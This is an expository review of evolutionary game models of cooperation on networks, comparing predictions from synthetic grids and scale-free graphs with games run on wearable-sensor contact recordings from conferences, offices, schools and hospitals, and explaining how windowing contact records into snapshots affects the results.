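# Evolutionary Games on Real Contact Networks and the Conclusions Drawn from Synthetic Graphs

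## The games, the imitation rules and what synthetic networks predict

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread when their payoffs depend on what others do. Biologists developed it in the 1970s, and it now covers subjects from viruses and cells to the spread of ideas among people (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010, *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*). Its best-known puzzle is cooperation. Someone who gives up some payoff to help a partner does worse than someone who takes the help and gives none, so in a population where everybody meets everybody, selection drives the helpers out.

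People do not meet everybody, though, and since the early 1990s researchers have asked whether a network of limited contacts changes the outcome of these games. They have mostly used synthetic graphs, meaning computer-generated grids, random graphs and graphs in which a few people have very many links. Since about 2013 some have rerun the games on contacts that wearable sensors recorded at conferences, offices, schools, hospitals and a science gallery. The predictions from synthetic graphs do not all agree, and each comes with modelling conditions that are easy to leave out when summarizing it.

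### Two games

In all of these models a player is a node in a network, a link joins two players who interact, and a player's degree is its number of neighbours. Each player is either a cooperator or a defector and treats every neighbour the same way.

Most simulations use the weak prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b > 1 against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0, including the exploited cooperator's. The game is called "weak" because a cooperator earns the same against a defector as another defector would. The only parameter to vary is the temptation b.

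Mathematical work mostly uses the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, and a defector does nothing. Two cooperators therefore earn b − c each, two defectors earn 0, and when the two types meet, the defector gets b and the cooperator gets −c. A cooperator with fifty defecting neighbours loses 50c in the donation game but nothing in the weak prisoner's dilemma, so the choice of game matters a good deal in networks where some players have that many neighbours.

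### Three ways of copying

Players look at their neighbours' payoffs and sometimes copy a neighbour's strategy, following an update rule rather than reasoning about the game.

Under imitation in proportion to the payoff difference, every player adds up the payoffs from all neighbours and then picks one neighbour at random. If that neighbour earned no more, the player changes nothing. If the neighbour earned more, the player adopts the neighbour's strategy with probability

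(neighbour's payoff − own payoff) / (D × k)

where k is the larger of the two players' degrees and D is the gap between what a successful defector and an exploited cooperator earn, which is simply b in the weak prisoner's dilemma. The denominator is the largest payoff gap that could arise between the two, so the fraction never exceeds 1. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks*, used this rule on sensor recordings.

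When b = 1.5, a defector with four neighbours, only one of them a cooperator, earns 1.5. Suppose that cooperator also has four neighbours, the defector and three other cooperators, and so earns 3. If the defector picks the cooperator for comparison, it switches with probability (3 − 1.5) / (1.5 × 4) = 1/4. It picks the cooperator with probability 1/4, so the chance of conversion in one round is 1/16. The defector has no chance of converting the cooperator, because the cooperator earns more.

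The Fermi rule, named after a function of the same shape in statistical physics, also has a player compare payoffs with one randomly chosen neighbour. Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, write the probability of copying as 1 / (1 + exp(−δ × difference)), where the difference is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own and δ is the strength of selection. With δ = 1, if the defector in the example picks the richer cooperator, it copies the cooperator with probability 0.82. If the cooperator picks the defector, it copies the poorer strategy with probability 0.18, a mistake that proportional imitation rules out. At δ = 0.01 the two probabilities are 0.504 and 0.496, so payoffs have almost no effect on copying.

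Weak selection means that payoffs from the game have almost no effect on whom people imitate. The usual justification for studying it is reasonable, since many things besides this one game affect that choice. Weak selection also makes the mathematics tractable.

In death-birth copying, a random player "dies", or in the social interpretation decides to reconsider, and takes over the strategy of one neighbour. Each neighbour's chance of being copied is proportional to its fitness, which is a baseline plus the game payoff, weighted by the strength of selection. The player's own payoff is irrelevant, and its old strategy is given no extra weight. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the rule with a vacated site that has eight neighbours. Four are cooperators, who together receive ten benefits and incur sixteen costs, and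 four are defectors, who together receive three benefits. If each benefit b is 5 and each cost c is 1, the cooperators' payoffs total 34 and the defectors' total 15. If fitness depends only on payoff, a cooperator fills the site with probability 34/49, about 69%. If the strength of selection is only 0.01, the probability is 51%.

### Clusters on grids

Nowak and May (1992) put the weak prisoner's dilemma on a square grid and had every player copy the best scorer in the neighbourhood. Cooperators survived by clustering. On a grid with four neighbours each, cooperators along a straight frontier earn 3 and the defectors facing them earn b, as in the worked example above, so the defectors copy them and the block of cooperators grows. A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing, while a lone defector inside a block of cooperators earns 4b and converts neighbours until no cooperators are left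 nearby to exploit.

Cluster shape also matters. EvoLudo, an online tutorial on evolutionary games, describes clusters that expand along straight boundaries but stay vulnerable at corners and rugged edges. On the four-neighbour grid, a cooperator at the corner of a square block earns 2. With b = 2.5, the adjacent defectors earn more than this but less than the 3 that a cooperator on a straight edge earns, so corners erode while straight edges hold.

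Hauert and Doebeli (2004) showed that local interaction often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game, although for a decade many people had concluded that it helps cooperation in general. In this game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Suppose getting home is worth 2 to each, and the work of shovelling subtracts 1, split equally if both shovel. Each gets 1.5 if both shovel, a lone shoveller gets 1 while the idle partner gets 2, and both get 0 if neither shovels. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, while the best reply to a cooperator is still to defect. The two strategies therefore coexist in a well-mixed population, and with these payoffs they balance when two thirds of the players cooperate. The same incentives make it hard for compact clusters to form, and on grids the share of cooperators often ends up below the well-mixed level.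 So even on the simplest synthetic network, the effect of local interaction depends on the game. The contact studies mostly use prisoner's dilemmas, which is the favourable case for clustering.

### Hubs

Everyone on a grid has the same number of neighbours, whereas in a scale-free network most people have a few links and a handful of hubs have very many. Scale-free networks are usually built with the Barabási–Albert model, which adds people one at a time and links each newcomer preferentially to those who already have many links.

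Santos and Pacheco (2005) simulated games on scale-free graphs and found far more cooperation than on homogeneous ones. Santos et al. (2006) then varied the inequality in degree from mild to extreme and reported that greater inequality favoured cooperation in every dilemma they tried.

The mechanism depends on accumulated payoffs. With b = 1.5, a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, 20 of them cooperators, earns 20. A defecting neighbour whose only link is to the hub earns 1.5 and copies the hub with probability 18.5 / (1.5 × 50), about one in four, each round. Each conversion raises the hub's payoff. If the hub defects instead, it earns 30 at first, but its payoff falls as its cooperating neighbours copy it. A cooperating hub with a higher payoff can eventually convert the defecting hub. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) gives much the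 same account of how clusters form around a cooperating hub.

When payoffs are accumulated, cooperation on scale-free graphs depends heavily on a few highly connected people. In simulations for *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, it was quite stable against random changes of strategy. When the changes targeted hubs, cooperation failed to recover within the simulated time in a sizable number of runs.

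### A threshold for cooperation

The simulations above start with a mixed population, run for a long time and report the share of cooperators. Work on weak selection instead measures the fixation probability, which is the chance that a single cooperator, placed at random in a population of defectors, eventually converts everyone. If the game had no influence, this probability would be 1/N in a population of N, since every player's strategy would have the same average chance of taking over. Selection favours cooperation when the probability exceeds 1/N. In the donation game, this happens when the benefit-to-cost ratio is above a critical value, written (b/c)*.

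Ohtsuki and colleagues found that under weak selection and death-birth copying, in a population much larger than the number of neighbours k, selection favours cooperation when b/c > k. When a cooperator and a defector compete to fill a vacated site, each has k − 1 other neighbours, and under weak selection the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them than the defector has. The cooperator therefore gains one extra benefit b but loses c for each of its k neighbours, so it has the higher average payoff when b > ck.

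The argument requires that the two competitors not be neighbours. Under birth-death copying, where a player reproduces in proportion to fitness and then replaces a random neighbour, they are neighbours. The cooperator's one extra cooperating neighbour no longer helps, because the defector has the cooperator as a neighbour. Both receive the same number of benefits but only the cooperator bears a cost, so selection never favours cooperation. The Fermi rule also compares two adjacent players, so it does not favour cooperation in the donation game at weak selection either. If a player reconsiders and may also keep the old strategy in proportion to its fitness, the condition is b/c > k + 2. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) confirmed that the outcome depends on the update rule in a broad class of weighted networks, in which all players have the same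 total link weight, and that some rules never favour cooperation there. A claim that a network supports cooperation is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the update rule.

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived their rule by approximation and checked it by simulation. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) treated it rigorously for regular graphs, meaning graphs on which everyone has the same degree. The general result came from Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*. For death-birth copying and averaged payoffs they showed that on any network

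(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

Here tₙ is the average time for which two players at the ends of a random walk of n steps hold different strategies before one strategy takes over. Tracing copying backwards through the network, as random walks that eventually meet, gives this time. As in the argument about the vacated site, a cooperator has to earn more than the average player two steps away, because players at that distance are its rivals for each vacancy.

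On a regular graph the three times have simple values. They are t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3, so

(b/c)* = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2)

For N = 100 and k = 6, the formula gives a critical benefit-to-cost ratio of 98 / 14.67 = 6.68, somewhat above the 6 given by the simple rule. With a thousand people and the same degree, it gives 6.06. In a small group, the threshold rises quickly as people have more neighbours. With N = 100, it is 12.25 at ten neighbours, 32.7 at twenty and 196 at forty. At fifty the denominator is zero, and beyond that the critical ratio is negative, so no benefit-to-cost ratio is large enough. On a complete graph, where everyone is connected, the formula gives −(N − 1), which matches the old result that cooperators lose in a well-mixed population.

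The negative values mark networks on which selection can favour spite, the strategy of reducing one's own payoff to harm someone else.

The threshold is exact only for weak selection, although simulations by Allen and colleagues on four types of synthetic graph with 100 nodes matched it well when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%. A lower threshold also does not always mean that a network is better for cooperation. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) makes this point with heterogeneous networks of 50 players, concluding that the critical ratio gives only partial information. In the formula behind the threshold, the fixation probability rises linearly with b, at a slope proportional to t₃ − t₁, and the critical ratio gives only the point where the line crosses 1/N. A network with a higher threshold but a steeper slope can therefore have the higher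 fixation probability when b is large enough.

### Do unequal numbers of neighbours help?

Unequal degree strongly favoured cooperators in the hub simulations, but in the weak-selection calculations it mostly hinders them. Ohtsuki and colleagues had already noticed that their rule, b/c > k, fitted scale-free graphs slightly less well than random graphs. The condition seemed necessary but not sufficient, and the fit was worse on irregular graphs with an average of ten neighbours.

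Allen and colleagues then computed critical ratios for 1.3 million random graphs of 100 to 150 nodes, drawn from ten generating models. Only 71% had a positive critical ratio, and every positive value was larger than the average degree. This alone does not show that heterogeneity raises the critical ratio, since a regular graph of 100 people with six neighbours each also has a critical ratio above its degree, at 6.68. Better evidence is that many graphs had a critical ratio fairly close to the average degree of a random neighbour, which is higher than the average degree in a network with hubs because many people are neighbours of a hub.

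*Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (Meng, Cornelius and colleagues, 2024) compared four networks, each with about 100 nodes and an average of six neighbours per node. The simulations used averaged payoffs and weak selection, with ten million runs for each fixation probability. The lattice had the lowest critical ratio and the scale-free network had the highest.

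Heterogeneity tends to raise the threshold, but there are exceptions even under weak selection. A star, one hub with many leaves, never supports cooperation under death-birth copying with averaged payoffs. Two large stars joined by a link between their hubs have a critical ratio of 5/2. When many stars are joined by linking all their hubs to each other, the ratio falls to 3/2, below the average degree of 2. These joined stars are extremely unequal networks, yet they are among the most favorable to cooperation that Allen and colleagues report. They also found small graphs with identical lists of degrees but different thresholds, so the arrangement of the hubs evidently matters as much as their size.

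Both results can be right. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* presents both in its introduction and ties the benefit of heterogeneity to strong selection. It is not fully clear which assumption produces the disagreement, because the two kinds of model differ in several ways at once and researchers have separated only some of them.

The best-studied modelling choice is whether payoffs are added up or averaged. The hub simulations add up a player's earnings over all neighbours, whereas Allen and colleagues, in their main model, divide by the number of neighbours. In the earlier example, the cooperating hub with 20 cooperators among its 50 neighbours has a total payoff of 20 but an average of only 0.4. The defector whose only link is to the hub still averages 1.5, so it will not copy the hub, and the hub may well copy it. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations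 with Heterogeneous Structures* (2013) compared the two conventions in otherwise identical simulations, on grids of 2,500 players and scale-free networks of the same size and average degree, with 500 runs each. It also analysed the star at weak selection and found that averaging makes cooperation much harder there, because a leaf still bears the full cost while its benefit to the hub shrinks to a small fraction. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) likewise treats it as known that most of the scale-free advantage disappears when payoffs are averaged.

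Neither convention is obviously correct. Adding up payoffs is natural if each contact brings in something real, and people with more contacts do collect more. However, *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* points out that under this convention, adding the same constant to every entry of the payoff table changes the outcome. A bonus of 1 per game gives 50 to a hub with 50 contacts and 1 to a leaf, so hubs gain status from the bonus alone. The choice of game also matters. The weak prisoner's dilemma has no negative payoffs, so with accumulation a large degree can only help. In the donation game, a cooperating hub with few cooperating neighbours runs up a large loss. Averaging removes the problem with the constant but may understate the effect of hubs.

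Accumulated payoffs cannot be the whole explanation, however. Ohtsuki and colleagues also summed payoffs over neighbours, but they used weak selection, and their scale-free graphs did no better than the simple rule. Under strong selection with proportional imitation, a rich cooperating hub does not copy its poorer neighbours, so it stays a cooperator long enough to convert them. Under weak selection, the hub copies its neighbours almost at random and, with many defectors around it, soon switches back. This explanation is an inference, because no single experiment in this group changes selection strength alone, but a result from Meng and colleagues supports it. When they had players reconsider at a rate inversely proportional to their degree, so that hubs rarely updated, the order of the four networks reversed. The scale-free network then had the lowest critical ratio, below its average degree,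 even though payoffs were still averaged and selection was still weak. Cooperation on unequal networks seems to need hubs that keep a strategy for a while, either because they accumulate high payoffs or because they update slowly.

The starting point may matter too. The hub simulations typically begin with half the population cooperating, so a cooperating hub can earn from its neighbours immediately, whereas fixation starts from one cooperator. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* examined how initially rare cooperators spread and found that the outcome also depends on how dense the network is. As the average degree rises, cooperation falls if payoffs are accumulated and rises if they are averaged, and the difference between the two conventions shrinks. This suggests that averaging alone does not reconcile the two literatures, because Allen and colleagues also average payoffs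 but found that a higher average degree makes cooperation harder and eventually impossible. Most of the classic scale-free simulations used an average degree of about four. Applying their conclusion to a denser network requires explicitly choosing a payoff convention and a selection strength, and nobody has measured either for people wearing sensors.

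## How face-to-face contacts are recorded and what the recordings contain

Most of the recordings come from SocioPatterns, a research collaboration that asks people to wear a small radio badge on the chest. Each badge broadcasts its identification number in very weak radio packets and picks up packets from badges nearby. *What's in a crowd?* (Isella, Cattuto and colleagues, 2010) gives the range as 1 to 1.5 metres. The human body blocks radio waves at this frequency, so two badges pick each other up only when their wearers face each other. Badges report these contacts to receivers in the building, which pass them on to a central computer.

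Researchers choose the range at which the badges detect each other. *Dynamics of Person-to-Person Interactions from Distributed RFID Sensor Networks* (Cattuto, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2010) describes a congress in Berlin with 575 participants where the range was 4 to 5 metres. At that range, the badges also registered people who were merely standing near each other, and more of the apparent groups had three or four members.

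A contact begins when two badges exchange at least one packet at the lowest power within a 20-second interval, and it continues until an interval passes with no packet. A 3-minute conversation detected without interruption appears as nine records, each with a time and two identification numbers. A greeting, an argument, and two strangers facing each other in a queue all produce the same kind of record.

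The badges have a better than 99% chance of registering two people who face each other at close range for 20 seconds, but people at a social gathering move around. Elmer, Chaitanya and colleagues (2019), in *The validity of RFID badges measuring face-to-face interactions*, filmed eleven people wearing similar badges at an after-work gathering for 77 minutes. The badges caught only 50% of the interaction time that coders saw in the video. When the coders saw no interaction, the badges also recorded none 97% of the time. Joining contacts of the same pair that were less than 75 seconds apart raised the share of interaction time caught to 65%, but lowered the accuracy for non-interaction to 94.7%.

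Part of the shortfall comes from different definitions of contact. The coders counted everyone in a group conversation as interacting with everyone else, but two people standing side by side and listening to a third do not face each other, so a conversation among three people can be recorded as two links instead of a triangle. *Contact diaries versus wearable proximity sensors* describes the same problem with neighbours in a lecture hall, who may talk without registering a contact. The interruptions also split single conversations into several, so some of the brief contacts and brief gaps in the records are probably artefacts. Merging an hour or more of contacts into one network hides most of these.

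### Bluetooth scans

Cardillo, Petri and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of time-resolved social interactions*, ran their games on two Bluetooth recordings. In Reality Mining, 75 students and 25 faculty members at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology carried phones that scanned for other phones within 5 to 10 metres every 5 minutes. At INFOCOM'06, a computer networking conference in a Barcelona hotel, 78 participants carried devices that scanned every 2 minutes. Neither system recorded which way people were facing, so two people working back to back in one office would count as in contact. Some pairs in these recordings stayed in contact for up to a day.

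Records of shared presence in the same places can be much denser than records of face-to-face contact. *Preferentiality and bandwidth drive tie activity in online and offline ego networks* (Adel, Bhuria and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. In a primary school in Lyon with 237 people, the average person had 13 face-to-face partners in one day and 182 partners by shared presence in another. In a hospital unit, where the same few people work close together, the figures were 14 and 17. The paper's broader claim, that shared presence is a poor proxy for social ties, is based on a five-day workshop and needs more testing, but the difference in density comes from simple counts.

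### The recordings

Three of the game studies use badge recordings. Li and colleagues, whose copying rule the previous section described, used recordings from a conference, an office and two years of a high school. Li, Meng and colleagues added a hospital ward in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation* (2026), and Zhao, Zhou and Li added a village in *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026). The recording from the Science Gallery in Dublin is a useful comparison, though neither these studies nor that of Cardillo and colleagues uses it.

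| Recording | People | Duration | Resolution | Distinct pairs | Game studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM Hypertext conference, Turin | 113 | 2.5 days | 20 s | about 1,000 a day | Li and colleagues, 2020; Li and colleagues, 2026 |
| Science Gallery, Dublin | over 14,000 | 3 months | 20 s | roughly 50,000 | none of these |
| Office building near Paris | 100 | 2 weeks | 20 s | about 755 | Li and colleagues, 2020; Li and colleagues, 2026; Zhao and colleagues |
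| High school, Marseille | 180 (2012); 327 (2013) | 7 days; 5 days | 20 s | over 2,000; 5,818 | Li and colleagues, 2020; Li and colleagues, 2026; Zhao and colleagues |
| Hospital ward, Lyon | about 75 | 4 days | 20 s | 1,139 | Li and colleagues, 2026 |
| Village | – | over 4 days | – | – | Zhao and colleagues |
| Reality Mining | 100 | about 5 months | 5 min | 2,114 | Cardillo and colleagues |
| INFOCOM'06 | 78 | 4 days | 2 min | 2,730 | Cardillo and colleagues |

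Several of the pair counts are estimates. Those for the Turin conference and the gallery are the number of people multiplied by the average number of partners in a day, divided by two. The office count is calculated the same way from an average of 15.1 partners over two weeks, reported in *Data on face-to-face contacts in an office building* (Génois, Vestergaard and colleagues, 2014). The exact figures for the hospital and for the school in 2013 come from a column labelled as active time in *Critical node detection in temporal social networks*. They are almost certainly pair counts, because the column's value for a large medical conference, 9,565, matches the number of pairs implied by the 47.5 partners per person that Génois and colleagues reported. The village is probably the one in rural Malawi that *How long do we stand our colleagues?* (2022) lists among earlier sensor studies.

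At INFOCOM'06, the Bluetooth conference, 91% of all possible pairs came within range of each other at least once, compared with a little over 40% in both Reality Mining and the hospital ward, 15% in the office and 11% at the school in 2013. The average INFOCOM'06 participant had 70 of the 77 others as neighbours. On a regular network that dense, the critical ratio would be negative.

### Short contacts, long gaps and daily rhythms

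Contact durations are very similar across the badge recordings. At the Turin conference, 20,808 twenty-second records merge into 9,865 contacts that last 42 seconds on average. The average is 43 seconds in the office and 56 seconds in the school in 2013. Most contacts are shorter than a minute, but the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very long contacts are rare yet far more common than they would be if every contact had the same chance of ending at each moment. Isella and colleagues found that the distributions for the conference and the gallery almost coincide, although people behave quite differently in the two places. Cattuto and colleagues found no typical duration between 20 seconds and several hours.

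The total time that pairs spend together is just as unequal. In the Turin data, dropping every pair that spent less than a minute together in a day cuts the average number of partners from about 20 to 7.5. A simulation that links every pair who met at least once, without counting time, gives a passing encounter the same weight as an hour's conversation.

The gaps between contacts are also heavy-tailed. Adel and colleagues measured this with a burstiness index, (σ − μ) / (σ + μ), where μ is the average gap between two contacts of the same pair and σ is the standard deviation. The index is 0 when contacts come at random moments and approaches 1 as they bunch together. It was 0.67 for the Turin conference, so the standard deviation was about five times the average. That figure covers a single day, so it is not due to gaps overnight. The index was 0.69 for the office, 0.76 for the hospital and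 0.74 for Reality Mining. The gallery had the lowest value, 0.38, perhaps because short visits leave no room for long gaps. Simulations can remove these bursts by shuffling the data, to test whether they help or harm cooperation.

Cardillo and colleagues show that contact activity also follows daily and weekly cycles in Reality Mining and daily cycles at INFOCOM'06, where there were fewer contacts toward the end. Pairs tended to stay in contact, or out of it, for hours. Génois and colleagues calculate that the office had on average 0.66 contacts at a time among 100 people, so in a simulation with one round per 20-second interval, people would usually have nobody to play with.

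### Few hubs, but strong groups

The face-to-face recordings contain few of the hubs that can sustain cooperation on scale-free graphs. In the daily networks that Isella and colleagues built, the number of people with k partners falls exponentially with k at the gallery and even faster at the conference, where the most common values of k are 15 to 20. The small populations also limit the size of hubs. With 113 people at a conference and an average of 20 partners a day, nobody can have even six times the average, whereas hubs in a large scale-free graph can have many times more.

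Li and colleagues (2026) nonetheless describe their contact networks as having relatively high degree heterogeneity. Both descriptions can be right, because they compare the data with different things. The 2026 study compares the recordings with artificial networks in which everyone has nearly the same number of neighbours. Any real half hour at a conference looks unequal by comparison, since some people are in a crowd while others are barely talking to anyone. This does not mean the data resemble the Barabási–Albert graphs in the classic simulations.

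People differ much more in how long they spend in contact than in how many partners they have. Total contact time at the conference and the gallery ranges from a few tens of seconds to well over an hour per person per day. In the recordings of Cattuto and colleagues, people with more partners also spent more time with each of them, which most network models do not reproduce. At the gallery, Isella and colleagues found the opposite. If payoffs depend on contact time, a cooperating hub at the conference might therefore earn more than its number of partners suggests.

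Real contacts also depend on how a place is organized. The office building housed five departments, and people mostly met colleagues from their own. The three scientific departments mixed to some extent in the cafeteria, but departments hardly mixed in the canteen. Génois and colleagues compared the recorded contacts with a model in which people who were in the same place at the same time met at random, and the real pattern was clearly different. They identified a small group of "linkers", who had about half their links outside their own department. Unlike the hubs of scale-free theory, linkers hold the network together without necessarily having more partners than others.

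### A conference and a gallery

The Turin conference and the Dublin gallery used the same badges, and contact durations were nearly identical, but their networks have different shapes. Most conference participants stayed for the whole event and kept meeting the same people. On a typical day, about 90% of them were within two steps of any given person. This was also true after Isella and colleagues randomly rewired the links while keeping each person's number of partners, so the conference network resembles a random graph in this respect.

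Gallery visitors stayed about 35 minutes and rarely came back, so someone who arrived at noon was unlikely to meet anyone who came after one o'clock. The daily network is therefore long and thin, with early visitors at one end and late ones at the other. On one busy day, it took six steps through the network to reach 90% of visitors, but only three after its links were rewired. On quiet days the network broke into separate clusters. The average visitor had about 8 partners, less than half the conference average.

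Isella and colleagues then simulated an infection that passes at every contact. At the conference it almost always reached everyone by the end of the day, while at the gallery it usually left many visitors uninfected. A strategy that people copy from one another would be limited in the same way, since a visitor who has left can neither copy nor be copied. The usual game models assume a fixed set of players and often replay the recording from the start until the outcome settles. This is an acceptable approximation for an office, where the same people return every morning. For the gallery, it would bring back thousands of people who never met again, and a fixation probability would have little meaning.

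### What the sensors miss

Almost every gallery visitor wore a badge, because the badges were part of an exhibit. Elsewhere participation was voluntary. About 75% of the Turin attendees took part, as did 100 of the 145 office staff, with participation ranging from 63% to 87% across departments. Some people lost their badges, forgot them or covered them up.

Cattuto and colleagues tested the effect of missing participants by deleting 60% of the badges at random from their data. The distribution of contact durations kept its shape, but missing people also reduce the number of recorded neighbours, and the predictions for cooperation depend on that number. If the 45 office workers without badges were as sociable as the rest, the true average over two weeks would be about 22 partners instead of 15. On a regular network, the formula for death-birth copying would then put the critical benefit-to-cost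 ratio at about 31 instead of 21. Office networks are not regular, so the exact numbers mean little, but the missing third of the staff could plausibly shift the threshold by half. Cattuto and colleagues also could not rule out that volunteers differ from people who refuse.

The recordings also omit contacts outside the building. When Génois and colleagues simulated an epidemic on the office data, they treated everyone as isolated at night and at weekends. This simplification is reasonable for a disease spreading within the office, but less so for behaviour, which people can also pick up from family and friends, or by phone.

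The largest omission from the recordings is cooperation. Badges do not register who helped whom, what the helper gave up or whether anyone noticed. Cardillo and colleagues acknowledge that the data were not collected to study how cooperation spreads and may not suit that purpose. Newer recordings add some information about the people. *Combining sensors and surveys to study social contexts* (2022) describes badge data from four scientific conferences, together with surveys of personality, motives for attending and impressions of the crowd. To run a game on these data, researchers would still have to invent the payoffs and decide who starts out as a cooperator.

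## How a contact record is cut into network snapshots

A sensor record lists pairs of people and the times they were in contact, but the games need a network on which people can play and copy each other. Researchers usually divide the record into stretches of time and merge all the contacts in each stretch into one network, called a snapshot. *Generating temporal networks with the Ascona model* (2025) describes the length of the stretch as a compromise, since short stretches contain too little structure and long ones lose the timing of contacts.

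In their 2020 study, Li and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Choose a window length, written Δt, such as one hour.
2. Cut the record into consecutive windows of that length that do not overlap.
3. For each window, take everyone in the record and link each pair that had at least one contact during the window.
4. Continue to the end. The number of snapshots is the length of the record divided by Δt, rounded up, so the last window may be shorter than the others.

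Players play and update their strategies for g rounds on one snapshot before the network changes to the next. If the time window Δt is as long as the whole record, there is only one snapshot, the aggregated network, which serves as the static comparison.

The Turin conference record spans 212,360 seconds, including nights, according to an early version of Li and colleagues' paper. One-hour windows divide it into 59 snapshots and 24-hour windows into three. The office record spans 987,640 seconds, so six-hour windows give 46 snapshots and 24-hour windows give 12. The games used windows of 1, 2, 6 and 24 hours for the conference and the school, and 6, 8, 12 and 24 hours for the office.

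### A record of six people

Suppose six people, A to F, wear sensors for fifteen time steps and have these contacts:

| Pair | Steps in contact |
|---|---|
| A–B | 1, 2, 5, 12 |
| B–C | 4 |
| D–E | 6, 7 |
| C–D | 9 |
| E–F | 11, 13 |
| D–F | 14 |

Windows of three steps give five snapshots. The first contains the link A–B; the second contains A–B, B–C and D–E; the third contains C–D and D–E; the fourth contains A–B and E–F; and the fifth contains D–F and E–F. Windows of five steps give three snapshots, and windows of eight steps give two, the second covering only seven steps.

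Li and colleagues measure how much the network changes by comparing each snapshot with the next. They count the links that appear in only one of the two, divide by the number that appear in at least one, and average over all successive pairs. They call the result "temporality", but "turnover" is a plainer name. It is 0 if the links never change and 1 if no link lasts into the next snapshot. With three-step windows, the first two snapshots together contain three different links, two of which appear in only one snapshot, so the fraction is 2/3. The next three comparisons give 3/4, 1 and 2/3, for an average of 0.77.

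| Window (steps) | Snapshots | Mean degree | Isolated people per snapshot | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.67 | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.17 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 15 (whole record) | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

Longer windows steadily raise the mean degree and leave fewer people isolated, but turnover rises before it falls. Three-step windows split the conversation that D and E have during steps 6 and 7, so their link appears in two successive snapshots. Five-step windows contain the whole conversation, and the pair does not meet again, so the link does not carry over to the next snapshot. With eight-step windows, A and B meet again in the next window, so their link survives.

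Real records behave similarly. In *Characterization of interactions' persistence in time-varying networks*, Bauzá Mingueza, Floría and colleagues (2022) computed the same measure without merging intervals and found a turnover between 0.51 and 0.53 for the Marseille school, a medical conference in Nice and the Lyon hospital. At this resolution, turnover mostly reflects how long contacts last. The average contact at the school lasts 2.8 intervals of 20 seconds, so it starts once, persists 1.8 times and ends once, which makes two changes in 3.8 comparisons, or 0.53. When they merged intervals, the school's turnover rose to a maximum at windows of roughly 50 minutes of recorded activity and then fell. A low turnover can therefore mean either that the windows are too short for conversations to end or that they are long enough for people to meet again.

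### People with nobody to play with

An isolated player earns nothing, has nobody to copy and keeps the same strategy until the next snapshot. When windows are three steps long, almost half the people in the six-person record are isolated at any time. Playing more rounds within a snapshot does not help, because the network stays the same.

Suppose A and B form an isolated pair in the first three-step snapshot, and A cooperates while B defects. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, A earns 0 and B earns b. Under imitation in proportion to the payoff difference, A then copies B with probability b / (b × 1) = 1, so both always defect after one round. In a snapshot that consists of separate pairs, cooperators cannot form clusters that protect them from defectors.

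How many people have no links in a window depends on how often they meet. *Quantifying the effect of temporal resolution on time-varying networks* (Ribeiro, Perra and Baronchelli, 2012) models contacts that happen at random moments. If a person starts contacts at rate a, and the average rate is ā, the chance of having no link in a window of length Δt is exp(−(a + ā)Δt). The office data of Li and colleagues contain 4,592 separate contacts among 92 people, or about 100 per person. Spread over ten working days of ten hours, that is about one an hour, for which the formula gives a 37% chance of isolation in a one-hour window and 2% in a four-hour window. The true shares must be higher, because office contacts come in bursts, so many of a person's contacts fall in the same window.

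Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated a random walker, which moves along a randomly chosen link whenever it can, on records of physics co-authorship and song ratings. With short windows the walker usually had no link to follow and was about equally likely to end up anywhere, but with long windows it ended up at the most active nodes, as on a static network. In the games, tracing a strategy back to its source also produces a random walk, at least under death-birth copying, so window length may determine whether a few sociable people become the source of most surviving strategies. Neither record covers face-to-face contact, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

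Zhao and colleagues add that in sensor recordings, shorter windows make people's numbers of neighbours more unequal, because some people are in conversation during a short window and others are alone.

### Links that never existed together

Every link represents a contact that took place, whatever the window length, but a long window combines links that never existed at the same time into one snapshot. Léo, Crespelle and Fleury (2018) point out in *Non-Altering Time Scales for Aggregation of Dynamic Networks into Series of Graphs* that merging contacts erases their order, which determines what can pass from one person to another.

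The last eight-step snapshot in the example has the links A–B, C–D, D–F and E–F. Over two rounds, D can copy F and then C can copy D, so F's strategy reaches C. This is impossible in the record, because C's last contact was at step 9 and F met nobody until step 11. A strategy could have travelled the other way, from C to D to F, but the snapshot allows both directions.

Léo and colleagues avoid false paths by letting a path use only one link from each snapshot, though this loses some real paths. When the game studies run many rounds on one snapshot, every link is available in every round, so a strategy can cross the network in whatever order the updates occur. Playing one round per snapshot would remove most of the resulting false paths, but it would also change how fast people learn relative to how fast they meet.

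Longer windows also give each person more neighbours, and the thresholds for cooperation depend on that number. Cardillo and colleagues report that a single five-minute snapshot in Reality Mining usually has between 100 and 200 links, while the aggregated network has 2,114. With 100 people, the mean degree is 2 to 4 in a snapshot and about 42 in the aggregated network, and they call the higher figure an artefact of aggregation. On a static regular network of 100 people, the formula for death-birth copying gives a critical benefit-to-cost ratio of about 3 when each person has three neighbours and 257 when each has 42. The data contain no such network, but the contrast indicates how much the window can affect a conclusion about cooperation.

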